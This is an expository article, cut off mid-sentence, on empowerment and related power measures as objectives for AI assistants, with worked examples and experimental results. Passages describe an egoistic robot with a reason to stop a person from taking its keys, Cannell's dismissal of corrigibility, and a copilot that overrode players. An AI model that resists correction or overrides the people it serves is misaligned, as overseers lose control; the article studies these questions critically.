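# Empowerment as an objective for AI agents, and the cases where it is undefined

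## How an agent's influence over its future is measured

Empowerment measures, in bits of information, how much influence an agent has over what happens next. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, so the measure applies to a bacterium, a robot or a person. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, as a general motive for animals and machines with no particular task, reasoning that it is better to have options, other things being equal. Researchers have since also used it as an objective for AI systems that assist people.

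Suppose a man stands in a hallway with four locked doors, and a robot has the keys but doesn't know which room he wants. The robot could guess from his behaviour and open one door, but it would sometimes open the wrong one. It could instead unlock all four and let him choose. *AvE* (2020) proposed this second kind of assistance, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extended it to language models that write code alongside a programmer. An engineer building such a robot needs a number that rises when the man's options widen and falls when they narrow. The exact definition of that number matters because the robot will act on whatever the number measures.

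### From actions to bits

The *state* is the complete situation at one moment, including where the man is and which doors are open. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or a probability for each action. The *horizon* is the number of steps the engineer looks ahead. The result of an action may depend on chance, so a model of the environment contains a probability p(s | a) for each result s of each action a.

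Information theory supplies the rest. The entropy of the result, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), is the uncertainty about S before anyone has looked, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. *Mutual information* is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once an onlooker learns which action the agent took:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

If all four doors are unlocked and lead to different rooms, and the man picks one at random, an onlooker starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about which room he will end up in. Learning which door he took removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between door and room is 2 bits.

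Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. *Channel capacity* removes that dependence by taking the largest value over every possible way of choosing the actions. Engineers use it to state how much a telephone line or a radio link can carry at best. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated the agent's body and its surroundings as such a line, with the agent's actions at one end and its own sensor, some steps later, at the other. Their n-step empowerment is

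E = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

where S is the reading of the sensor after the last of the n actions. The agent settles the whole sequence in advance and does not adjust it on the way.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a standard introduction to the subject, derive that when chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can bring about. A man in a hallway with four doors to four rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the doors open into the same room, he can bring about only three results, and the value is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. If every door is locked, he stays in the hallway whichever door he tries, and the value is 0.

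An agent can have many more action sequences than distinct results. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent that can stay put or step in any of four directions on an infinite square grid. After n steps, it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. At five steps, there are 3,125 action sequences but only 61 possible final cells, so the agent's empowerment is 5.93 bits.

Unreliability can lower empowerment by much more than the failure rate. For example, a two-position switch might do the opposite of what its user asks one time in ten. If the user asks for "on" and "off" equally often, the lamp's state has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the switch's position still leaves −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, so the switch's capacity is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The 10% failure rate removes nearly half the capacity because nothing marks which attempts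 failed. If each failure visibly blew a fuse instead, the capacity would be 0.9 bits.

### What an agent could do and what it does

Suppose the man in the hallway goes to the kitchen every time. The mutual information between his actual choices and their results is then zero, but the capacity is still 2 bits because all four doors are open. A robot that maximised the information in his actual behaviour would have a reason to make him less predictable, which would not help him. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes the related point that maximising this information requires randomness, which people pursuing a goal tend to avoid.

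The literature uses "empowerment" for two quantities, which causes some confusion. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates *potential* empowerment, the most information an agent could transmit from its current state, from *effective* empowerment, the amount it does transmit when it behaves in a particular way. In the paper's analogy, a hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to the summit, where many trails begin, and stays there, while one who maximises effective empowerment goes down the trails. The 2005 definition is of potential empowerment, and "empowerment" on its own has that meaning here.

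Skipping the maximisation and assuming that the agent takes all its actions equally often can understate its influence, as *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) shows with two examples. In one, an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is about 0.05 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), as though the agent had almost no choice. The capacity is log 2 = 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit, which is correct for an agent with two possible futures. The error grows with the horizon. In the other example, two actions have different results, but most longer sequences end in a state with no exit. With equal probabilities, the effective number of choices drops from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, while the capacity still gives 2.

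When outcomes depend partly on chance, finding the maximum usually requires a numerical search. The usual method is the *Blahut-Arimoto algorithm* from 1972, which works as follows.

1. Give every action sequence the same weight.
2. For each sequence a, compute d(a) = Σ p(s | a) ln [p(s | a) / p(s)], where p(s) is the probability of result s under the current weights. This number is large when a sequence leads to results that the others seldom produce.
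3. Multiply each weight by e raised to d(a), then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Repeat until the weighted average of d(a), which is the running estimate of the capacity, stops changing.

In the 100-action example, the rare result starts with probability 0.01, so the weight of the hundredth action goes up by a factor of 100, and each of the others goes up by a factor of 1/0.99. After rescaling, the hundredth action has half the weight and the other 99 share the rest. The estimate reaches ln 2 after this one round, but noisy environments take more rounds.

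The method requires heavy computation because there are so many action sequences. Five possible actions at each of ten steps give nearly ten million sequences, and the computation for each round of Jung and colleagues' version grows with the square of that number. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, judged the method too slow for a robot to use while operating and substituted an approximation. Much of the practical work on empowerment consists of such approximations, so working systems often do not maximise the exact quantity in the definition.

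### What the designer has to choose

Somebody has to choose the sensor, the horizon and the resolution of measurement before applying the formula, and different choices can completely change the result.

The original paper shows how the choice of sensor affects measured empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on their grid that the agent could push. When the sensor registered the positions of both the agent and the box, five-step empowerment rose towards the box, up to 7.79 bits, because different routes to the same cell could leave the box in different places. When the sensor registered only the agent's position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as with no box, although the agent could still push the box. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) gives a general result for worlds without chance: a sensor can never increase measured influence, and it preserves all of it only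 if it distinguishes the final states that matter for the capacity. In the hallway, a designer who records only which room the man ends up in will get the same figure whether or not the man can turn on the light there.

The horizon matters just as much. With a horizon of one step, an agent shut in a cell whose walls are one step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. In a maze of 100 squares, ten-step empowerment ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and is highest in squares from which many others are close. Salge and colleagues point out that at 100 steps every square can be reached from every other, so empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere and gives an agent maximising it no reason to prefer one square to another. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings too powerful to find any situation better than another. A sensor that records every past action has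 the same effect, because every action sequence then counts as a different result.

The designer's choice of resolution can create false differences in empowerment. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a uniform line in steps of 0.2, while the designer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 the agent can reach 1.3, which rounds to 1, or 1.7, which rounds to 2, so it appears to have one bit of empowerment. At 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it appears to have none. Unless the rounding reflects what the agent can perceive, an agent that maximises empowerment will travel to the half-way points even though it has no more influence there.

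*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) sets out the 2005 formula and two alternatives. The 2011 version lets the agent react to what it observes along the way, and adds up the influence of its actions on each later observation (*directed information*). The 2025 version, developed in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), lets the designer choose separate time windows for the actions and the observations. An agent that can react never has less empowerment than one that plans all its actions in advance, and it can have more when chance is involved. *Active Inference* (2026) also distinguishes *objective* empowerment, computed from how the world really works, from *subjective* empowerment, computed from how the agent believes it works. If the man wrongly thinks that all four doors are locked, his objective empowerment is 2 bits and his subjective empowerment is 0, and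 a robot could raise the latter by telling him the doors are unlocked.

### Infinite capacity

Rooms and grid cells can be counted. Positions, speeds and angles vary continuously, and there the original definition breaks down unless something limits precision. The simplest continuous channel shows it. Let the agent choose a number A, and let the sensor read S = A + Z, where Z is random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of variance N. Let the average of A² be at most P, a limit that engineers call power. The capacity is then

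C = ½ log₂ (1 + P/N)

With P = 1 and N = 1, the capacity is half a bit. With N = 0.01 it is 3.33 bits, and with N = 0.000001 it is 9.97. Every hundredfold cut in the noise adds about 3.3 bits, and at N = 0 the capacity is infinite. A real number has infinitely many digits, so an agent that can set and read one exactly can store any amount of information in it.

Daubt and Redder (2026) conclude in *C-STEP*, a study of mobile robot navigation, that empowerment is infinite in every state of a continuous system without noise. That makes it useless for comparing states. The man in the hallway can stop at infinitely many points on the floor even behind four locked doors, so his empowerment is infinite whether or not the robot unlocks any of them.

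The usual remedy is to add noise. Jung and colleagues added a little Gaussian noise to their simulations, which can be read as a limit on what the agent's sensors can tell apart. Noise alone is not enough if actions can be arbitrarily large, because the agent could space them so far apart that the noise never blurs two together. In the formula, C also goes to infinity as P grows. The value is finite when there is both a noise level and a power limit. Daubt and Redder replaced the capacity with the logarithm of the volume of space that the robot can reach without a collision. In simulation, a drone trained with this term in its reward got past an obstacle in up to 99% of 100 test layouts, compared with 82% without it.

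It also brings in a number that somebody had to pick, and the power limit can reverse the order of two states. Salge and colleagues noticed this with a simulated pendulum. When an action can affect several independent quantities, each with a strength σ, the capacity is the sum of ½ log₂ (1 + σP) over those quantities, with the available power divided among them in the best way. Compare a state with a single channel of strength 4 and a state with two channels of strength 2:

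| Power limit | One channel, σ = 4 | Two channels, σ = 2 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 bits | 0.58 bits |
| 2 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 10 | 2.68 bits | 3.46 bits |

An agent does better with the one strong channel when it is weak and with two when it is strong. In the pendulum simulations, a controller with little power swung the pendulum up and balanced it, which is the behaviour empowerment is best known for. With more power, it left the pendulum hanging.

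### Whose empowerment

An AI can maximise its own empowerment or somebody else's. Shah, Polani and colleagues call these two kinds of agent egoistic and altruistic in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026). An egoistic agent picks the action that leads to the state where its own capacity is largest, while an altruistic agent does the same for another agent's capacity. In the hallway, an egoistic robot counts the rooms it can enter itself. It has no reason to unlock anything for the man, and it has some reason to keep him where he is if he might take the keys away.

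For the altruistic robot, the actions at the sending end of the channel are the man's. The robot's behaviour belongs to the environment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write this as an average over what the robot might do:

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here a is the person's action, b is the robot's action, π is the robot's policy, and P is the probability of the next state given both actions. Changing π changes the channel from the person's actions to the next state, and the robot looks for the policy that gives this channel the highest capacity. To do this, it needs a model of what the person can do, but it doesn't need to know what the person wants.

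### No value, no single value, and a value that misleads

Empowerment can be undefined, and the standard case is a continuous channel without noise. A program that computes it for such a channel will still return large finite numbers, because computers round. Salge and colleagues note that, in every state of such a simulation, the value can rise to the logarithm of the number of available actions, and they call the result meaningless.

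Empowerment can also have *no single value*. Two engineers may model the same hallway with different but sensible horizons, sensors or power limits, and find that their robots rank the same two situations in opposite orders. The definition does not settle which of them is right, though sometimes a fact about the world does. If a robot is measuring a man's influence over his future, for example, a known limit on his eyesight fixes the resolution, but no such fact determines how far into his future the robot should look. A measure is *undefined* if it has no finite or consistent value, or if it has several that are equally valid.

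A measure can be well defined and still fail to capture what it was meant to measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built an example with a person who has four possible goals and three steps to reach one. Under one policy, the robot makes all four goals reachable. The person can reach any one of them at any of the three steps, or reach none, so there are 13 possible outcomes and the person's empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. Under the other policy, the robot blocks every goal and gives the person a board of seven switches that do nothing of interest. At each step the person can flip one switch or leave them all alone, which gives eight choices per step and an empowerment of 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore chooses the second policy, and adding more switches widens the gap without limit.

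Noise, power limits and a well-chosen horizon do not help here, because the figure of 9 bits is correct. Ji and colleagues prove something similar for continuous systems: a state can have unlimited empowerment and still give the agent almost no advantage when it is given a task. One response is to count only influence over things that somebody might want, which requires a list of possible goals. Even that would not cover people who want fewer options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which argues for empowerment as an objective, concedes that a family with a child has fewer places to go on holiday, and that nobody wants an assistant to keep families from having children for that reason.

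## The case for an AI that maximises people's influence without knowing their goals

The main argument for empowerment as an objective rests on the claim that whatever a person wants in the long run, more influence over the future will help them get it. The argument does not require people to want options for their own sake. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) builds a full argument on this claim about influence and applies it to AI systems more capable than people.

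### From unknown goals to common means

Cannell starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals seek many of the same means. A woman who wants to cure a disease and a man who wants to sail round the world both do better with health, money, knowledge and a long life. The further in the future their goals are, the more alike their early plans look.

1. People's long-term goals differ, change over time and are hard to state.
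2. Over a long enough period, the best plans for nearly all of those goals pass through the same general means, and empowerment measures how much of those means a person has.
3. A person's long-run options can therefore stand in for their long-run values.
4. An AI that maximises those options will serve the values without learning what they are.

Cannell thinks maximising people's influence is safer than teaching an AI a detailed model of human values. He argues that the values that differ most from empowerment are also the most likely to change over the coming centuries, so an AI that learned them wrongly, or stopped them from changing, could do lasting damage. A reader replied under the essay that those same values determine what future people would use their influence to create, which is a good reason to care how they change.

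Cannell also argues that human values mostly grew out of empowerment. A newborn is about 100 billion neural cycles away from having children (100 cycles a second for 32 years), which is too far ahead for any brain to plan for. Evolution therefore gave people drives such as curiosity, play and the pursuit of status, which help with almost any distant goal. He names sex and reproduction as the main exception.

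Cannell argues that anyone who fears a selfish AI should accept that an altruistic one is feasible. Cannell expects a highly capable AI to have a model of the world that includes itself and other agents. A selfish AI would use this model to predict its own future, estimate its own empowerment there, and choose the plan that raises it. To build an altruistic AI, an engineer would keep the same machinery but give it a person's predicted future instead. Most technical objections to the altruistic AI would therefore apply equally to the selfish one.

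Cannell admits that this similarity creates a problem. Both AIs would begin by gathering resources and knowledge for themselves, so people could not tell from an AI's early conduct which kind they had built. He would rely instead on tests in sealed simulations and on inspecting the AI's internal workings. He also sees no use for *corrigibility*, an AI's disposition to let people correct or stop it, if the AI already has the right objective. That leaves people very little protection if the objective turns out to be slightly wrong.

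Channel capacity must be modified before it can serve this purpose, because the formula covers every possible sequence of keystrokes, including those that nobody could work out. For example, some string of characters would give anyone who typed it control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so the formula counts that money as already within everybody's reach. Cannell proposes counting only what a person could feasibly do, which requires a realistic model of that person's mind.

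The "almost" in Cannell's title refers to a larger limit, which is that empowerment stands in only for the long-term part of what people value. An AI that maximised people's long-run options would always favour saving money over spending it on a good dinner, because saved money keeps more options open. Cannell accepts this, and proposes that the AI learn people's short-term wants directly and use empowerment for the rest.

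The size of "the rest" depends on *discounting*, which means giving less weight to benefits the later they arrive. If a person gives each year 95% of the weight of the year before, the years beyond the twentieth carry 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the total weight. At 80%, those years carry only about 1%, so long-term empowerment stands in for almost nothing the person cares about. An engineer could shorten the AI's horizon to match, but Cannell warns that shortening it too much undoes the convergence, because plans for different goals are similar only while the goals are far away.

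### Free gains and trade-offs

The argument depends mostly on its second step. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) provides a way to test that step. Tarsney wrote about whether AI systems would seek power over people, but his theorems hold for any agent whose goals an observer does not know, including a stranger whom an AI is trying to help.

In Tarsney's model, an agent goes through a series of choices and chance events and ends at one of three or more outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a *lottery*, a probability for each outcome. The agent assigns each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much it values that outcome, and picks the plan with the highest average utility. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utilities at random in a way that favours no outcome over any other. He excludes only agents indifferent between all outcomes.

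Two of his results support Cannell. If one option gives the agent every lottery that another option gives, plus others, the random agent is more likely to choose the larger one. If the larger option extends the smaller one in every direction, so that any lottery in the smaller can be improved for any goal, the agent chooses the larger with probability 1. With some idealisation, staying alive and getting free information fit the first case, and money or energy may fit the second. Empowerment is consistent with both rankings, as long as the sensor can tell the outcomes apart, because extra lotteries never lower a channel's capacity. There is therefore a strong case for an AI giving someone knowledge or money when doing so takes nothing else away.

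Most real choices involve giving something up. Tarsney constructs a case that can be illustrated with four towns. A woman's employer will send her to one of them, and her AI assistant can get her one of two concessions. The first lets her veto a town, after which the employer picks at random among the other three. The second lets her name a town, which then has a probability of one half, with one sixth for each of the others. Suppose she dreads one town and likes the other three equally, so that the bad one has utility 0 and the rest have 1. Or suppose she strongly wants one town and is indifferent among the others, so that her favourite has utility 1 and the rest have 0.

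| Concession | Average utility if she dreads one town | Average utility if she longs for one town | Her empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto a town | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.415 bits |
| Name a town | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.208 bits |

An AI that maximised her empowerment would always get her the veto, which would serve her badly if she longed for one town. A different formula would not help. Tarsney proves that if a ranking covers every pair of options, random agents will not always tend to follow it, because in some pairs the better option depends on what sort of goals the agents have. Empowerment assigns a number to every finite situation, so it is such a ranking.

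Earlier theorems of this type, including the one behind the altruistic agents described below, assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney drops that assumption, so his positive results are more general and his negative result is harder to avoid by changing the setting.

Cannell could reply that trade-offs shrink as influence grows, since somebody with enough resources could get the town they want and avoid the one they dread. Tarsney partly agrees, finding that convergence predicts choices best for agents close to *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A very capable AI might bring one person close to it, though doing the same for several people who disagree is harder. Tarsney also notes that in a world like the present one, even the most powerful people are far from absolute power, and pursuing power can deprive them of a quiet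 private life.

The random agent also differs from a real person in another way. Tarsney's draw gives every distinguishable outcome the same chance of mattering, including the positions of the seven useless switches in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example. To correct for that, a designer has to put in some knowledge of what people care about, and then the AI is no longer ignorant of their goals.

### Empowerment in place of Asimov's laws

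The idea of giving robots this objective is older than Cannell's essay. In 2017, Salge and Polani's *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* proposed replacing the laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction with three channel capacities that a robot could compute from a model of its surroundings. Asimov's laws, in order of priority, forbid a robot to harm a person or allow harm through inaction, require it to obey orders, and require it to protect itself. A real robot could follow them only if it understood what "harm" and "order" mean.

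The person's empowerment replaces the law against harm, since injury and imprisonment reduce empowerment and death brings it to zero. The robot's own empowerment replaces self-protection. For obedience, Salge and Polani used the channel capacity from the person's actions to the robot's later states, which is high when the robot responds reliably to each instruction and differently to different ones. *AvE* recounts that earlier work on computer-game companions had used the channel in the other direction, from the companion's actions to the player.

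The obedience measure is a capacity, and it can differ greatly from obedience in the ordinary sense. A robot that always swapped left and right when following instructions would score as well as an obedient one, because capacity does not depend on which instruction produces which result. The three quantities can also conflict, so a designer has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### Simulated people with hidden goals

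In most experiments on this kind of assistance, researchers give a simulated person a goal, hide it from the assistant, and measure how well the person does. This is a fair test of whether widening someone's options helps them reach a goal the assistant doesn't know, but it doesn't test the long-run part of Cannell's argument, because the person always has one fixed goal, at most a few minutes away. Cannell himself expects empowerment to work worst under these conditions.

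*AvE* put a simulated person on a grid with blocks too heavy for them to move. The person walked greedily towards a goal cell, and the assistant could push the blocks. To estimate empowerment, the researchers simulated 1,000 random paths and took the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements. The main rival was *goal inference*, in which the assistant keeps a list of possible goals and updates their probabilities as it watches the person move. In one version, four blocks walled the person in at the centre of the grid, and the researchers ran 100 trials with random goals:

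| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal among them | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Sampled empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Variance of final positions | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant learned nothing new, and both stayed there until time ran out. An assistant maximising empowerment would clear the block away. This approach was slower than good goal inference, though, and the starting position suited it, because giving more freedom to a person walled in on four sides is the same as helping them. When two blocks trapped the person in a corner instead,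 goal inference already succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials.

The last method in the table replaces capacity with the variance of the positions a person might end up in, which is fast enough to compute while a real person plays. However, variance can be higher for someone who can reach fewer positions. Someone who can reach only the two ends of a corridor, at positions 0 and 10, has a variance of 25 and an empowerment of 1 bit, while someone who can reach all eleven positions from 0 to 10 has a variance of 10 and an empowerment of 3.46 bits.

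The same team used the variance method with human players of *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player uses thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A software copilot overrode the player's command only when it rated the command much worse than its own best choice. Its reward was the game's score plus a weight times the player's estimated empowerment. *AvE* reports that the empowerment term significantly raised the players' success rate, because the copilot learned to steady the craft. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft can reach more places from the air than from the ground. Hovering would lose this advantage if fuel were limited and the copilot looked further ahead, so the problem was partly its short horizon.

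The variance method and the path-sampling method both need a simulator in which to try out the person's actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn only by watching. They tried three substitutes for capacity:

- the number of states the other agent can reach in n steps
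- the entropy of its state after n steps
- the entropy of its next action

The second measure equals the mutual information between actions and results when results are deterministic and the agent follows its usual policy. The third takes the least computation, but it falls when an agent knows exactly what it wants to do, so an assistant could raise it by leaving the agent undecided.

In Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments, another trained program, called the leader, stood in for the person. In one test, the leader had to pass through a door to reach an apple, and the door stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. They report that their assistants did about as well as assistants trained directly on the leader's reward, and sometimes better. Cannell cites these results as early support but also describes a failure. When the reward lay at the end of a tunnel, an assistant with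 a long horizon got out of the leader's way, but one with a short horizon blocked the entrance, because a tunnel offers the leader few places to go.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaced capacity with effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does, and added it up over time, with later steps counting for less:

E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

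Here aₜ is the person's action at step t, s⁺ is a state at a random later time, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. To estimate empowerment, the researchers trained a neural network to tell real future states from random ones, once with the person's action as an input and once without. The difference between the two results shows how much the action reveals about the future.

The paper also proves a version of Cannell's claim. If a person tends to choose better actions more often, with a consistency β, then for γ close enough to 1

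√E ≤ (β/e) J

where J is the person's average reward over all possible goals and e is about 2.718. More empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. The theorem assumes that goals are spread evenly over all states and that the person can reach any state given enough time. The proof also treats the distant future as independent of where the person starts, which excludes choices that close something off for good. And a guaranteed minimum cannot rank two assistants: the one that gives the person less empowerment may still bring them more reward.

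For the main test, the researchers used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate recorded play took the part of the person. The average scores in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Variance method from *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
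| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment scored highest in all three layouts, but an assistant that moved at random beat or roughly matched the other two methods in each. In the Cramped Room, effective empowerment scored 91 and the random assistant 69. In the Coordination Ring, the empowering assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, following the partner's lead even though filling a second, nearly full pot would have finished a dish sooner. No real person took part in any of these tests.

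### Language models that stop at a decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, published in October 2025, applied effective empowerment to writing code. It starts from a common complaint that coding assistants write long blocks of code, which programmers accept and then have to repair where the assistant guessed wrong. The researchers wanted an assistant that would write the obvious part and stop.

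Training needs only finished programs, with no ratings from users. The researchers cut each program at a random point and asked a language model, which had not seen the programming problem, how predictable the following text was. They took the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a threshold and trained the assistant to write exactly that stretch. The link to empowerment is an inequality. What a programmer types next cannot carry more information about the finished program than its own entropy:

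I(next word; later text) ≤ H(next word)

When the assistant writes a word that was almost certain, the programmer gives up hardly any influence and reaches the next real decision sooner. But the method never computes how much influence the programmer has afterwards, so its results could come from a good rule about when to stop, whether or not empowerment is a good goal.

In the simulated tests, larger language models played the programmer on 554 competition problems. They accepted or rejected each suggestion, then added a few words of their own. The comparison assistants were either untrained or trained to write a fixed or random number of words. The table gives the share of problems solved with the empowerment-trained assistant, then with the best comparison assistant.

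| Assistant model | Gemma 3 27B as programmer | Llama 3.3 70B as programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% vs 7.0% | 28.2% vs 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% vs 10.1% | 21.8% vs 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0% vs 10.1% | 24.9% vs 17.4% |

The empowerment-trained assistant came first in every pairing, although the gap between 21.8% and 19.8% is about the size of the statistical error. The average gain over a trained rival is stated as 192% in the paper's abstract. In the full results, the average gain over the rival trained to write 20 tokens (words or parts of words) is about 107%, and only one of the six pairings comes near 192%. Language models also wrote the programs used for training, so this part of the work involved no human text or human choices.

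Eighteen people then tried the assistant in a blind comparison. Each worked on one Python problem for 25 minutes alone, and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant had empowerment training, and the other was the same small model without it, limited to 20 tokens at a time. Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use the empowerment-trained assistant (p = 0.015). It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other, and its suggestions were half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. They did not find its suggestions significantly more relevant.

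These are the most direct signs so far that people like an assistant built this way, and they mostly concern its restraint. After a pilot, the researchers lowered the threshold for total probability from 80% in the simulated tests to about 6% in the version people used, so the assistant they liked was far readier to guess than the simulated one. The paper reports what participants preferred and how they edited, but not whether they solved more of the problem. The researchers also chose both problems and supplied the tests, so none of the 18 participants brought their own goal.

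## The case for measuring which goals a person could attain

Channel capacity counts every result equally, whether or not the person wants it, so a man with seven useless switches can have more empowerment than a man who can walk into any of four rooms. Several researchers propose counting goals instead. The AI starts from a list of things a person might want, estimates how likely the person would be to get each one if they tried, and combines the estimates into a single number, the person's *attainment power*. The AI still doesn't need to know which goal the person actually has, but it does need the list, which is the source of most problems with attainment power.

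### An average over possible rewards

The idea has an ancestor in research on whether AI systems would seek power for themselves. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, represent a goal as a *reward function* R, which gives every state a number. An agent that pursues R perfectly from state s collects a total reward V*(s, R), in which a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its full size. Turner and colleagues average this total over a probability distribution D of reward functions, make two corrections, and call the result POWER:

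POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, R) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, a reward the agent can't change. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite however far ahead the agent looks.

Take three men. One is shut in a single room. Another has a room and a balcony, and can stay in the room as long as he likes but must come back from the balcony after one step. The last has two rooms and can stay in either. Suppose that the reward of each place is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The shut-in man gets 1/2 per step on average, and the man with two rooms gets 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers. The man with the balcony can enjoy it only every other step, so he falls in between. Now suppose instead that D contains a single reward function, worth 1 in the shut room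 and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Situation | POWER, random rewards | POWER, all reward in the shut room |
|---|---|---|
| Shut in one room | 0.50 | 1 |
| Room and balcony | 0.59 | 0 |
| Two rooms | 0.67 | 0 |

The ranking of states therefore depends on the distribution. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a suitable distribution gives the highest POWER even to a state the agent can never leave. In response, they use symmetry to prove that if one state's options contain a copy of another's, with only the names of the places changed, then the state with more options has at least as much POWER for most distributions. Swapping the names turns any distribution that favours the state with fewer options into one that favours the other.

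The theorem is useful for predicting what an unknown agent will tend to do, but less useful for building an assistant, because the assistant has to calculate with one particular distribution and the theorem does not determine which one.

Salge and colleagues found that empowerment has a problem with long horizons, and POWER has the same problem. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 the difference is at most 0.01, so a robot that looks far ahead has almost no reason to save a person from small, reversible setbacks.

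### The chance of attaining a goal

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham turned the idea into an objective for an AI that serves people, which they revised in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They were inspired by the economist Amartya Sen's *capability approach*, which defines how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. Their working hypothesis is that an AI can be both safe and useful without knowing what anyone wants.

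This approach replaces reward functions with goals that a person either attains or doesn't. A goal is the set of all states in which it counts as attained. For example, "the man is in the kitchen" is the set of all states in which he is in the kitchen, whatever else is true. This loses a lot of detail, since a person can't partly attain a goal or want one goal more than another. But every goal has a chance of success between 0 and 1, and one person's intense desires can't outweigh everyone else's.

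The robot computes this chance backwards from the future. Let C(s, g) be the person's capability to attain goal g from state s.

- If g already holds in s, then C = 1.
- If the world has come to an end in s and g doesn't hold, then C = 0.
- Otherwise, C = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′.

C is the probability that the person reaches the goal, discounted by a factor of γ for each step. If γ = 0.9 and a man can reach the kitchen with certainty in two steps, C for that goal is 0.81.

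The average over next states depends on what the person does, so the robot needs a model of how a person with goal g would behave. The main form of POWER assumes that the person pursues the goal perfectly. Heitzig and Potham (2025) assume a more realistic person, who acts out of habit part of the time and otherwise picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the person's own estimate of how well the action serves the goal. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they make fewer mistakes.

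The model also assumes that the person expects the robot to take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. This gives the robot a reason to make promises, because each promise removes a bad possibility from the person's calculations and lets them plan better. Heitzig and Potham say the assumption isn't meant to be realistic.

In a model like this, attainment power may have no single value. A person who doubts that an action will work takes it less often, so it works less often, which confirms the doubt. Heitzig and Potham construct a case with one person, two states and one goal in which, for some values of β, the equations have three solutions, ranging from pessimistic to optimistic. The 2026 paper avoids this by taking the person's behaviour as given and assuming that the world never returns to an earlier state. Those assumptions make the calculation tractable, but people go back to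 places and adapt their behaviour to the assistant they have.

### From many goals to one number

Once the robot has a C for every goal on the list, it computes
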